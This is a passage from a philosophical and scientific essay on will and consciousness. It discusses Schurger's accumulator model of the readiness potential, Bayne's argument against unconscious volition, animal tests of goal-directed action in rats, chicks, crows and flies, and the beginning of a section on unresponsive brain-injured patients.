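Libet assumed that the brain had decided to move by the time the readiness potential began. Schurger and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2012. They supposed that activity in the brain's movement system goes up and down at random, and that a person in Libet's experiment moves when it happens to cross a threshold. They described how this activity, *x*, changes over a short time Δ*t* with the equation

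Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

*I* is a constant push towards moving, which comes from knowing one is supposed to move at some point. *k* is a leak that drains activity faster when there is more of it. *ξ* is random noise and *c* sets its size. The values that best matched how long people waited before moving were *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, with *c* fixed at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298.

Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k* = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance. This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. With noise, *x* wanders around that level, typically by about 0.1 either way, and eventually crosses the threshold and triggers a movement.

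Random wandering can produce a smooth rise when we average it. Suppose we look through many years of July temperatures, pick out each day when the temperature first passed 30 degrees, and average the days leading up to it. Because warm days tend to follow warm days, the average will climb gradually towards 30. But nothing four days earlier settled when the hot day would come, and in other years an equally warm spell faded away. The average climbs steadily because we chose only the spells that ended in a hot day.

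The same thing happens in the equation because the leak is slow. With *k* = 0.5, a random excursion shrinks by half in about 1.4 seconds on average. For this kind of noise, the average path up to a high point roughly mirrors the average path down from it. If *x* is 0.08 above its resting level when the person moves, it was on average about 0.04 above that level 1.4 seconds earlier and about 0.02 above it 2.8 seconds earlier. (The real curve is somewhat steeper near the end, since *x* cannot already have crossed the threshold.) Plotted backwards from the movement, these averages form a slow rise that looks much like the readiness potential, even though no decision was made when the rise began.

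Schurger and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people. They chose the values in the equation using only the waiting times, and the same values closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (*r*² = 0.96) until 150 milliseconds before the button press. This is more impressive than a direct fit, because they did not adjust the equation to match the potential.

Schurger and colleagues also repeated Libet's task with unpredictable clicks, and told participants to press the button as fast as they could whenever they heard one. If brain activity is always fluctuating, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and the response should then be faster. As predicted, the EEG voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative on trials with fast responses than on trials with slow ones. The participants could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict.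 They might by chance have been about to move anyway, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when that happened, and left those trials out.

On this account, the brain becomes committed to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press on average, so Libet's gap disappears. Schurger and colleagues said that the readiness potential could reflect random activity, but did not claim to have proved that it does. Their model removes a reason for thinking that conscious will comes too late to cause movement, but it does not include the feeling of an urge, so it cannot show that the feeling causes the movement.

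In this model, the person still contributes to the movement even if noise determines when it happens, because noise accounts for only part of the activity. The constant push takes *x* to 0.22, about three-quarters of the way to the threshold, and the push is there because the person agreed to move. Schurger and colleagues give the example of somebody who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. Random activity may determine the exact moment of each sip, but the person put the cup there to drink from it.

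Other researchers doubt that noise is essential. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, re-examined the evidence for the accumulator model. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, describe a rival model that explains much of the same data, in which activity climbs in a straight line on each trial, at a speed that varies between trials. Here too, the start of the climb is not a special event that we could call the decision.

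An experiment with mice suggests that brain activity before a self-initiated action has more structure than pure noise. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice several seconds prior to movement* (2022) reports that researchers could predict when a mouse would pull a lever, three to five seconds in advance, from recordings across the cortex. In a human experiment by Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, described in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), people waiting for a target could choose to skip ahead, or had to skip when told to. Their EEG varied less from trial to trial just before they skipped by choice, which suggests that the brain was preparing in a consistent way. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased before the person acted.

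### Choices that matter

In Libet's task, nothing depends on when the wrist moves, and the participant has no reason to prefer one moment to another. Uri Maoz and colleagues examined the difference between such arbitrary choices and consequential ones in 2019. In the accumulator equation, we can represent a good reason to act now as a stronger push. With *I* = 0.2 instead of 0.11, *x* would head for 0.4 and cross the threshold in under three seconds even without noise, so chance would have much less influence on when the person acted. Even if noise determines when someone flicks a wrist, then, it may have little to do with a decision to accept a job, and philosophers who defend the will have usually cared more about decisions of that kind.

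Huang and colleagues tried to study actions with a purpose. They gave people a minute at a time to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Now and then, the researchers played a tone between words and asked whether the person had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. From two experiments with 51 people, they estimated that intentions became conscious more than a second before typing began. The EEG also showed activity like the readiness potential, which was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention.

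The year before, Gavenas and colleagues had concluded instead that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention. Their participants pressed a space bar whenever they liked, but if they heard a tone, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move. Some earlier studies had found a readiness potential before the tone when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that in some of those cases the person had been too close to moving to stop. When they excluded the trials in which somebody pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds after the tone, the build-up no longer distinguished the yes trials from the no trials. A build-up appeared when they put the excluded trials back among the yes trials.

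I suspect the tasks explain some of this disagreement. A person who has just thought of "giraffe" has something more definite to report than a person who may or may not press a bar soon. But the typists may have been reporting that they had found a word, rather than that they intended to move a finger. Huang and colleagues also had to estimate when the typing would have begun, because the tone interrupted it. The other experiment's weakness is that it rests on finding no difference among 20 people who gave relatively few yes answers.

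Huang and colleagues draw on a theory with two thresholds. At a low level of preparation, people can report an intention if asked, and at a higher level they notice it unprompted. Libet's 200 milliseconds would then mark when people noticed an intention they could have reported earlier. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since Gavenas and colleagues also asked people directly.

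### The anarchic hand

These experiments assume that people become aware of an intention sooner or later. It is a further question whether someone could will an action without ever being aware of doing so. Bayne argues that this is impossible. By a volition he means an event that starts and guides an action, as opposed to an intention, which a person can have while asleep. A volition can fail. In an example from William James, a man whose arm somebody is holding down tries to raise it and believes he has done so. (Tests of awareness in unresponsive patients also use movements that do not happen, by asking the patient to imagine them.)

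The hardest cases for Bayne come from anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes and to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. One hand does things the patient does not want it to do. It may grasp a door knob, lift a cup of scalding tea to the patient's lips, or seize the steering wheel while the patient is driving. Patients try to hold it down with the other hand, and one complained that it "will not do what I want it to do".

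The hand's movements clearly have goals, so something in the patient's brain must represent those goals and guide the hand. The patient seems to learn what the hand is doing only by seeing or feeling it, as we learn what another person is doing. One might conclude that the hand acts on an unconscious volition.

Bayne thinks the movements of an anarchic hand involve no volition. Nearby objects trigger them, regardless of what the patient knows or wants. He compares this with a person on a diet who reaches for a doughnut at an office party. The dieter also acts against a resolution, but would stop on hearing that the doughnut was poisonous or that resisting it would earn them a million dollars. Bayne believes, to the best of his knowledge, that neither piece of news would stop an anarchic hand, but he does not report any test of this.

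If he is right, the anarchic hand is a problem for the will criterion. Its movements look purposeful, and it belongs to a conscious person, but the movements are not a sign of that person's will. A defender could reply that purposeful behaviour must try different means to the same end, which a hand that only grabs whatever is in front of it does not do. Testing this reply would require seeing whether an anarchic hand that failed to open a stuck door would try another way.

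As with Huxley's paralysed man, it is also unclear how much the patient can report. Damage to the corpus callosum may prevent the parts of the brain that control speech from receiving information about what happens elsewhere. So when a patient disowns the hand, this is good evidence that the speaker did not will the movement, but weaker evidence that nothing in the patient's brain was aware of it.

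### Bayne's argument

Bayne draws a general argument from the anarchic hand:

1. Volition belongs to the person as a whole, not just to some part of the person.
2. Anything that belongs to the person as a whole must be able to contribute to central coordination, which brings together what the person believes, wants and intends.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordination.
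4. So there can be no unconscious volitions.

Bayne considers the first premise self-evident. If I decide to walk along a beach, the decision is mine, whereas the calculations that get me between the boulders belong to parts of my brain. He takes the idea behind the second premise from the philosopher Ian Phillips. The argument relies most on the third premise, which Bayne supports with evidence about perception. Information that we perceive unconsciously can speed up or slow down our thinking, but we cannot use it in deciding what to do. Pierson and Trout give the example of people with blindsight, who say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Even when they are thirsty, they do not reach for a glass of water there.

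This example shows that people need conscious information to decide, but not that the deciding must also be conscious. I cannot decide to pick up a glass I know nothing about. Once I know about it, though, my decision might guide my hand without my experiencing the decision.

The argument also has a gap between its second and third premises. The second requires only that a volition be *able* to contribute to central coordination. An unconscious volition might have that ability because it could become conscious in a moment, just as a sleeping person can be able to speak French. The argument rules this out only if "able" means able while still unconscious, and an opponent need not accept that every volition must meet this stricter condition.

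### Absent-minded actions and experts

Many everyday actions seem to be counterexamples to the third premise. People pace while lost in thought, or tap their fingers during a conversation, apparently without noticing. Bayne agrees that these are real actions, because they respond to what the person knows. Someone pacing a room would stop if they saw a venomous snake. But he replies that the person is aware of pacing, though only in the background, much as people can be aware of things they are not attending to.

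That may be true, but it is hard to see how to check it. Asking people whether they are aware of pacing draws their attention to it. We could instead infer the awareness from the fact that they would stop for the snake, but that assumes only conscious representations can be coordinated in this way, which is the premise we were testing. This reasoning is circular in much the same way as the definition of will.

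Action slips raise a different problem. Bayne describes a father who normally drops his son at kindergarten but has to keep him one day because it is closed. He drives to work with his mind on his job and leaves the child asleep in the car. The father was aware of parking and walking to his office, but his knowledge about his son did not come to mind when it should have. Bayne takes this to show how much depends on information becoming conscious. But the father presumably found his office without thinking about the route. If knowledge of the route can guide somebody without coming to mind, unconscious representations may contribute more than Bayne allows. Bayne could answer that this knowledge only produced conscious perceptions and volitions along the way, or that it guided parts of the father and not the father himself.

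Experts are another difficult case, since a skilled pianist seems to play best without thinking about individual notes. Bayne replies that experts still know what they are doing, unlike a patient with an anarchic hand. He adds that practice enlarges the unit of action a person wills, so that a beginner wills each finger movement, while an expert wills a whole phrase and parts of the brain handle the finger movements. Reid said much the same about the drummer.

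It is a sensible description of skill, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Whenever someone finds a movement that the expert wasn't aware of, Bayne can say that the volition was some larger unit, not that movement. To test the theory, we would need to identify volitions without relying on whether they are conscious. His own standard, whether the movement responds to what the person believes and wants, might let us do this. If a pianist softens a single note because a child has fallen asleep nearby, that movement seems to meet the standard whether or not she notices making it.

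### Unconscious volition and its defenders

David Rosenthal thinks that a volition can be conscious or unconscious. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in that state. The thought is separate from the state, so any state, including a volition, could occur without it. He therefore thinks the readiness potential in Libet's results is, or comes from, a volition that starts out unconscious and becomes conscious about a third of a second later.

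Bayne answers that Rosenthal makes his theory look more obvious than it is. We say that people are conscious of their conscious states, but we also say that people smile their smiles, and a smile is not separate from the act of smiling it. He adds that the versions of the theory closest to brain science describe relations between representations in parts of the brain rather than a person's thoughts, so they do not directly imply that a person could have an unconscious volition. I think the first reply shows that Rosenthal needs evidence for his theory, and the second leaves open whether a person could have an unconscious volition.

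Libet's results no longer provide that evidence very well. If the accumulator model is right, the early readiness potential is not a volition of any kind. Alfred Mele, who also holds that volitions can be unconscious, pointed out that nobody knows how often the readiness potential occurs without a movement. If this happens often, the potential is more like an urge than a volition, because people do not act on many of their urges. Mele accepted unconscious volitions mainly to defend free will against Libet. If a decision can be a person's own before they are aware of it, it matters little that their brain was active first.

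Peter Carruthers goes further than either of them. As Bayne explains, he argues that the way human cognition works gives no support to conscious will, though he does not claim that a will must by its nature be unconscious. If so, the will criterion is mistaken, because people might have wills and be aware of a great deal without ever exercising a will through awareness.

### Is consciousness for willing?

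Pierson and Trout take the opposite view from Carruthers. They propose that consciousness evolved because it makes voluntary movement possible, and that it has no other ultimate function. In their view, willing is basically an effort of attention, like trying to follow a lecture when tired. Experience provides the things to attend to. Nobody can choose to think about something without already being at least dimly aware of it, so people choose from what is at the edge of their awareness.

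They think this makes an animal more flexible. In their example, a zebra without consciousness always runs from lions, and so runs into a herd of elephants and dies. A conscious zebra might override the impulse and freeze. They contrast this with the digger wasp *Sphex*, which leaves its paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it checks inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it does this every time somebody moves the cricket.

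Pierson and Trout conclude that consciousness is present where we need voluntary control and recedes elsewhere. They cite experiments in which researchers play the activity of a single motor neuron through a loudspeaker as clicks. Some people learn to produce drum rolls with the neuron within about half an hour, but people who are unaware of the clicks do not learn. Awareness also fades as a skill becomes automatic. A learner driver has to think about braking and steering, while an experienced driver just thinks about getting home.

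This pattern fits their hypothesis, but it would also appear if consciousness helped with learning anything new and voluntary control were just one of the things that benefited. Their evidence is about what people can do with conscious information, and it does little to show whether awareness exists for the sake of movement.

Pierson and Trout also make the hypothesis much riskier than it needs to be. They hold that a voluntary act is neither determined nor random, and is not the result of any algorithm. They accept that this would require a new force of nature or a new property of a known one. Part of their argument is that if a person's beliefs were determined, their truth could not be why the person holds them. But a calculator's answers are correct even though they are fully determined. Pierson and Trout also argue that a program cannot correct every error, because its error-correcting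 routine may itself contain errors. They admit that people have the same weakness, but do not explain why undetermined attention would avoid it.

One could drop the new force and still hold that consciousness helps animals to control their behaviour flexibly. Pierson and Trout reject this because brain processes alone would then control the behaviour, and consciousness would have no role. That follows only if consciousness is something more than those brain processes, which a materialist would deny.

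Even if they are right about animals, their hypothesis does not give an observer a test for will. They accept that somebody might program a robot to look as if it were pausing and deliberating. They argue that a dog hesitating between chasing a squirrel and returning to its owner is different, because they see no reason why natural selection would make a dog seem to deliberate if it were only following a program. But selection could have favoured the pause itself if it gave the dog's brain time to compare two courses of action. The dog would then look as if it were deliberating whether or not it was aware of anything.

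## Goal-directed and spontaneous action in animals, 1981–2026

A rat cannot report when it felt an urge to move, so researchers cannot give it Libet's task. Psychologists who study animals have mostly asked the more modest question of whether a rat presses a lever for food because it knows what pressing brings and wants that, or because it has learned to press whenever it sees the lever. They call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed action. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, point out that volition has been hard to test or measure, whereas goal-directed action has a clear definition that experimenters can apply.

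### Two conditions for a goal-directed action

For an action to count as goal-directed, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine require the animal to be sensitive both to whether its act causes the outcome and to how much it currently wants that outcome. A rat that keeps pressing a lever when pressing makes no difference fails the first requirement, and a rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants fails the second. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, animals that meet both choose actions because they think these "lead to outcomes that they presently desire".

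A little arithmetic shows how the conditions fit together. Let *p* be the chance of a pellet in the next few seconds if the rat presses, *q* the chance if it doesn't, and *v* how much it wants the pellet. Ignoring effort, the advantage of pressing is

*A* = (*p* − *q*)*v*.

If *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0 and *v* = 1, then *A* = 0.5 and pressing is worth the effort. An animal that meets both conditions should press less if either *p* − *q* or *v* falls.

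*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard test of the first condition, in which a rat learns to press for pellets and then gets the same pellets whether it presses or not. This raises *q* to the level of *p*, so *A* drops to zero, and rats press less. Food can still follow a press as often as before, so an animal that simply repeated actions that food had followed would have no reason to stop.

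Tolman's mazes were less suited to testing whether behaviour is goal-directed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that it is hard to control which stimuli guide a rat through a maze, and that the rat may approach food merely because it is attracted to the food and the cues around it. Such a rat would run towards food whether or not running helped it get the food.

### The devaluation experiment

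The classic test of the second condition comes from two Cambridge psychologists, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). It went roughly like this:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind, which came regardless of what they did.
2. With the lever out of the way, the experimenters fed the rats one of the foods and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Some rats fell ill after the food they had earned, and others after the free food.
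3. The lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

*A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) recounts that rats that had developed an aversion to the food they used to earn by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had developed an aversion to the food they were given for free.

The design rules out two simpler explanations. Pressing produced no food during the test, so the rat could not find out by trial and error that the food it earned had become disgusting. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes it ill. With the free food as a control, both groups had been ill and had come to dislike something they ate during training, so general misery would have affected them equally.

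The rat's behaviour shows more than the headless frog's did. The frog wiped away acid that was on its skin at the time, but the rat changed its behaviour because of a fact about food that was not present.

Researchers can also run this test without making the animal ill. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and is then given as much as it wants of one of them. If it now neglects the action that used to produce that food but keeps performing the other, tiredness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

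Apparently, hunger alone doesn't make a rat want a particular food enough to work harder for it, and the rat first has to learn the food's value by eating it while hungry. Balleine trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full, then tested them when they were hungry, without giving them any food. Only rats that had already eaten the new food while hungry pressed faster.

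### How an action becomes a habit

A rat can also fail the devaluation test with a lever it once pressed to get food. Pennartz and colleagues attribute such habits to overtraining. After many repetitions, seeing the lever is enough to trigger a press, and the rat keeps pressing even after it has learned to dislike the food.

One explanation is that the rat now relies on a stored score for pressing, *Q*, in place of working out the advantage afresh. Each press moves the score a little towards the reward *r* that followed:

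new *Q* = *Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*),

where *a* is a small number such as 0.1. Suppose long training has brought *Q* to 0.9. The illness happens away from the lever, so it cannot change this score, and the rat returns to the lever with *Q* still at 0.9. It will stop eventually, because unrewarded presses lower the score, but it will stop no sooner than a rat that still likes the food.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. A rat that presses faster eats more if food arrives after a certain number of presses, but gains very little if food becomes available only after a certain time. Devaluing the food has generally reduced pressing more in rats trained on the first schedule, as one would expect if rats stay sensitive to the result when they can see that their effort affects it. Other results suggest that habits form once the reward becomes predictable, perhaps because the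 animal then pays less attention to what it is doing.

Showing that an action is a habit is also harder than showing that it is goal-directed, and *Hierarchical Action Control* calls it "not straightforward". If a rat presses less after its food is devalued, that is positive evidence that the action is goal-directed. If it doesn't press less, it may have formed a habit, or it may not have learned to dislike the food very much.

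Even so, the test makes Reid's distinction between habit and will measurable. A rat can press the same lever in the same way for different reasons at different times, and an observer who never changed the food could not tell the difference.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Approaching food looks as purposeful as pressing a lever, and animals need much less training to do it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built an alley in which a hungry chick that walked towards food ended up further from it. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved a food cup in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If the chick stepped 1 centimetre towards the cup, the cup moved 2 centimetres away and the gap grew by 1. To reach the food, the chick had to walk away from it until the cup caught up.

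For comparison, other chicks had a cup that moved only half as far as they did, so they had to walk further than usual but in the usual direction. In half of each group, the walls and everything else the chick could see moved with the cup. There were 40 chicks in all, four days old when training began, and each had ten trials a day for ten days. A trial counted as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute.

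| What moved | Successes when it moved twice as far as the chick | Successes when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks could walk and wanted the food. While it was running, half of the chicks whose whole surroundings retreated never mastered even the easiest starting position, 7.6 centimetres from the cup. The more active ones repeatedly chased the cup to the far end of the alley.

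Hershberger was testing Powers's theory that animals control what they perceive. In an ordinary alley, a chick that wants the cup closer walks forward and sees the cup grow larger, which reduces the error between what it perceives and what it wants to perceive. In the reversed alley, walking forward increases the error, which makes the chick walk more. A thermostat wired backwards would fail in the same way, running the cooler on a cold night. The theory predicted this failure, so the result supports it.

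The chase was not goal-directed by Dickinson and Balleine's first condition, since the chicks kept doing the one thing that kept them from eating. Hershberger would still say that they intended to see the cup get nearer. Both descriptions seem right, and the difference matters for the will criterion, because an animal can have a goal in Powers's sense without any grasp of how its movements affect that goal. James's frog swam down in order to get up, and these chicks mostly failed to do the equivalent.

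But one chick in the hardest group succeeded, missing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways, facing the wall, and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was right in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon, it saw the cup and chased it like the others. Many chicks in the cup-only group also learned to walk to the spot where the cup would meet them, but then started turning towards the food too early and got worse. Seeing the food seems to have overridden what they had learned. The chicks were very young and had hardly walked before, so the experiment doesn't show that a grown hen would do as badly.

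### Crows that call on cue

Birds call when they see food, rivals or predators, and it is often unclear whether they do so voluntarily or involuntarily, as in a scream. A similar distinction appears in patients with a certain kind of brain damage, who can't smile when asked but smile readily when something pleases them. Brecht, Hage and colleagues (2019), in *Volitional control of vocalizations in corvid songbirds*, proposed three criteria for a voluntary call. The bird must call in response to an arbitrary signal with no emotional meaning, and the call must follow the signal closely in time. The bird must also call reliably after the signal but hold back when it is absent or a different signal appears.

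Three carrion crows learned to watch a screen showing a white square. In four-fifths of trials the square turned blue after one to five seconds, and in the rest it stayed white. A crow that called within three seconds of the change got food. Over ten sessions the crows called on 91 to 94 per cent of the blue trials and never called on a white trial.

A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell could also meet the three criteria, though nobody thinks it salivates at will. The second task deals with this problem better. Two of the crows had to learn the colours the other way round, which took each of them three days. They then had to learn to stay silent for food when they saw a new turquoise square. Salivation would have followed the turquoise square, because it also signalled food, but the crows mostly kept quiet. In one session, a crow called by mistake on only 5 of 193 turquoise trials.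 Excitement about the coming food can't explain calls that occur with one food signal and not with another.

Habit is harder to exclude. Brecht and colleagues contrast voluntary calls with emotional ones, whereas the devaluation test contrasts goal-directed actions with habitual ones. A crow could have formed a habit of calling at white and waiting at turquoise. Neither task changed how much the birds wanted their reward, so neither shows whether they would have stopped calling for a food they disliked.

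Later work makes it less likely that crows' calling is a simple habit. Crows can control how many times they call, according to *Exploring Anatomical Links Between the Crow's Nidopallium Caudolaterale and Its Song System*, although the nerve pathways responsible are still unknown. *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows* tests crows that must alternate between calling and another kind of action. People and monkeys perform worse at such switches, and the study reports that calling places its own demands on crows' executive control. A bird that merely let each signal trigger its response would have no obvious reason to perform worse when switching, though it might if one habit interfered with another.

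### Rats that steer with brain activity

In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) asked whether rats could control activity in their own brains, and not only the movements of their bodies. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. If you know which cells are firing, you can usually tell where the rat is.

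Lai and colleagues first had rats run on a ball surrounded by a screen. Running moved the rats through a virtual arena one metre square. They got a drink whenever they reached a tall marker, which then moved to a new place. After about 40 minutes, a computer could decode each rat's position from its place cells. The researchers then disconnected the ball, and the display moved the rat towards another place only when its hippocampus produced the activity pattern for that place.

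Three rats managed this, and a fourth failed. The three took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a marker, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, but the computer's smoothing accounted for a few of the extra seconds. To check that the rats hadn't just wandered into the markers, Lai and colleagues kept the rats' paths but reassigned the markers at random, and found that the same paths would have taken far longer to reach them. The rats often ran anyway, especially at first, but on 10 of 161 trials they reached the marker while staying still.

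In a second task, the rat stayed at the centre while its brain activity moved an object. The rat received a drink for as long as the object touched the marker. On average, the rats held the object 15 to 19 centimetres from the goal. For one 44-second stretch, the ball didn't move at all.

The rat pursued the same goal with almost no visible behaviour, by producing the right brain activity instead of running. In Janelia's *Rats have an imagination, new research suggests*, Tim Harris, one of the researchers, described the rats as learning to "think about that place, and no other place". That may be what happened, but the results don't require it. The rats generally turned to face the marker, and perhaps wanting to get to a visible place is enough to activate the cells that represent it. Coulter (2024) weakens this objection, because rats in that study learned to activate the cells for a target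 location to earn rewards, without any cue to the location. The activity often jumped straight to the target without passing through the locations in between.

### Flies with nothing to respond to

The crows called when they saw a coloured square, and a marker showed Lai's rats where to go. To study self-initiated action, an experimenter has to remove such prompts. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, came close to doing this with fruit flies. They glued each fly to a fine copper hook and suspended it, flying in place, inside a blank white drum. An instrument recorded how hard it was trying to turn. Nothing the fly did changed what it saw, but over half an hour it made hundreds of sudden attempts to turn left or right. Maye and colleagues recorded 13 flies in this condition, and two other groups of 13 that could steer by something they saw.

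The flies made too many long pauses between turns for the turns to be just noise in the brain, occurring at random at a steady average rate. If a fly turned this way, at an average of *k* turns a second, the chance of a pause longer than *t* seconds would be e^(−*kt*). At one turn every two seconds, fewer than 1 pause in 100 would exceed ten seconds.

A more complicated kind of noise could still explain the pauses, for example if the fly's restlessness varied at random. Maye and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of each fly's pauses, which should make no difference if the order carries no information. Shuffling made a difference for the flies but not for a simulation of random restlessness. Finally, the team tried to forecast each fly's turning from its earlier turning. Nonlinear equations, in which small differences can have large effects, did better than linear ones. The improvement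 was small for the pauses and clearer in the raw recordings. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later reanalysed the data with other measures and again found little randomness.

Maye and colleagues concluded that an unstable process in the fly's brain, which they called an initiator, starts the turns. It may follow strict laws, but tiny differences in its state grow so quickly that nobody could predict the next turn exactly. In Schurger's account of people flexing their wrists, by contrast, noise largely determines when they move. If activity in his model starts afresh after each movement, the order of the pauses between movements should carry no information. The comparison is only suggestive, since a fly trying to turn is not much like a volunteer in a laboratory.

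Björn Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly study, has prominently defended the view that this kind of spontaneity is the biological basis of will. The 2007 paper already claims that the initiator makes "genuine spontaneity" a biological trait even in flies, and equates this with voluntariness. One argument for this view is that unpredictability is useful. A male house fly can follow a female's turns with a lag of about 30 milliseconds, and he would catch her more easily if he could anticipate them. The pattern of long and short flights is also close to the best way to search for scarce food.

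The other part seems more important for the will. Before an animal can learn that pressing a lever brings food, it has to press the lever without any past experience that would lead it to do so. By trying things unprompted, it discovers which events depend on what it does. If so, goal-directed action develops from self-initiated action. Maye and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Their experiment with flies in the white drum could not test it, because the flies' turns had no effect.

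None of this makes the individual turn purposeful, because a habit of searching can be useful even when no single turn has a purpose. The statistics also don't distinguish an animal from a device very well. Maye and colleagues built a computer model from three linked generators, one of which activated the other two, which produced left and right turns. When they made the model unstable, it had the same nonlinear signature as the flies. They stress that its turning then no longer looked like a fly's, which is a fair point against the model, but it still shows that a simple mechanism can produce the signature. Whether unpredictability is evidence of a will at all became a central issue in the tests that philosophers and engineers proposed for machines.

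### Does passing show awareness?

Pennartz and colleagues think that goal-directed action is some evidence of consciousness. In their view, conscious experience gives an animal a survey of its whole situation, combining sight, sound, touch and the position of its own body. Reflexes and habits don't require this survey, because a single stimulus is enough to trigger them. An animal making a complicated decision has to weigh effort, danger, obstacles and several possible rewards at once, and the researchers find it hard to see how it could do this without such a survey.

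The argument is weakest where it moves from the survey to experience. An animal needs the information in the survey, but having that information is what Pernu calls access consciousness, and it doesn't follow that having it feels like anything. Pennartz and colleagues reply to such doubts that an animal without the survey would be groping in the dark. That is true, but the sceptic was imagining an animal that has the survey and no experience.

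Dickinson and Balleine acknowledge the limits of the devaluation test. They say that neither knowing that an act causes an outcome nor anticipating the outcome's value strictly requires consciousness. A simple planning program illustrates this. It estimates from experience *p*, the chance of food if it presses a lever, and *q*, the chance if it doesn't. It then calculates *A* = (*p* − *q*)*v*, where *v* is the food's value, and presses only when *A* is above zero. If *v* is set to zero while the lever is away, the program will not press when the lever returns. It will also stop pressing if free food makes *q* equal to *p*. It therefore passes both of Dickinson and Balleine's tests with simple arithmetic.

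Researchers use such programs to explain what rats do. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a model with a slow planning system and a fast habitual one. The model plans when better information about its options is worth the delay, and otherwise relies on habit. After long training, it still plans when two options are nearly equal in value, but acts from habit when one is clearly better. If a model like this is right, a rat's success in the devaluation test has the same kind of explanation as a computer's.

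Pennartz and colleagues treat goal-directed action as one of six indicators of consciousness. The others are a brain with suitable anatomy and activity, humanlike patterns in detecting things and judging one's own perceptions, memory for particular events, susceptibility to illusions, and ways of moving and reaching that suggest a stable view of the surroundings. They compare the set to the scale doctors use to grade a coma, in that more evidence gives a higher score and no single item is decisive. They leave out simple learning, which Romanes took as a sign of mind, because some forms of conditioning work even under anaesthesia.

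Rats do well on this approach, largely because of their brain anatomy. They have the same main connections between the thalamus and the cortex that human consciousness seems to depend on, and their brain activity differs between waking and deep sleep in much the way ours does. Birds don't have a layered cortex, so the argument for crows has to rely on structures that do a similar job, while the planning program has nothing comparable.

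Behaviour might still add evidence where the brains are similar, although critics could object that this approach abandons behaviour for anatomy, as Sion did when he separated the cat from the robot. Blindsight suggests that people need conscious information to decide what to do. Suppose people could pass a devaluation test only when they were conscious of the food and of what their action did. A rat that passed would then probably be conscious of these things too, because its brain resembles theirs. The same inference would not apply to a program that passed, because the human results are not evidence about the process it used.

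## Asking unresponsive patients to act at will, 2006–2026

Some people with severe brain injuries cannot take any test that requires them to move. They may open their eyes for part of the day but never do anything that looks deliberate. Doctors and relatives apply the will criterion when they decide how to treat these patients, and sometimes whether to withdraw the treatment that keeps them alive.

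The usual diagnoses already depend on something like volition. *Covert Cognition in Disorders of Consciousness* (Schnakers, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes patients in a vegetative state as opening their eyes but showing no "oriented or willful behaviors". Patients in a minimally conscious state do show some, even if they only follow a moving object with their eyes. Doctors call this state "plus" if the patient also follows commands or speaks intelligibly, and "minus" otherwise. The paper reports that diagnosis from behaviour is wrong in about 40 per cent of cases. This can happen because the patient is tired, stiff or hard of hearing, or because the room is noisy.

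Reid's example of a man who tries to speak after a stroke shows why such errors are hard to avoid. Nachev and Hacker (2010) describe the general problem: people show by acting and communicating that they can think, and unresponsive patients can do neither. From 2006, researchers tried to get round this by looking for willed brain activity instead of purposeful behaviour.

### Imagining tennis

The neuroscientist Adrian Owen first looked for signs that vegetative patients understood speech. Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?* recounts that he played them sentences containing words with two meanings, such as "dates" in a sentence about a bowl of fruit. The ambiguity makes a listener's brain work harder, which shows up in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen. A 30-year-old man who had had a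 stroke showed the same pattern as healthy people. But other doctors asked "but is he conscious?" when Owen told them that a patient was perceiving speech.

A brain can process language without any sign that the person is aware of it, so Owen needed a task that the patient would have to carry out on purpose. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts patients who show only language processing in a separate category from those who follow commands.

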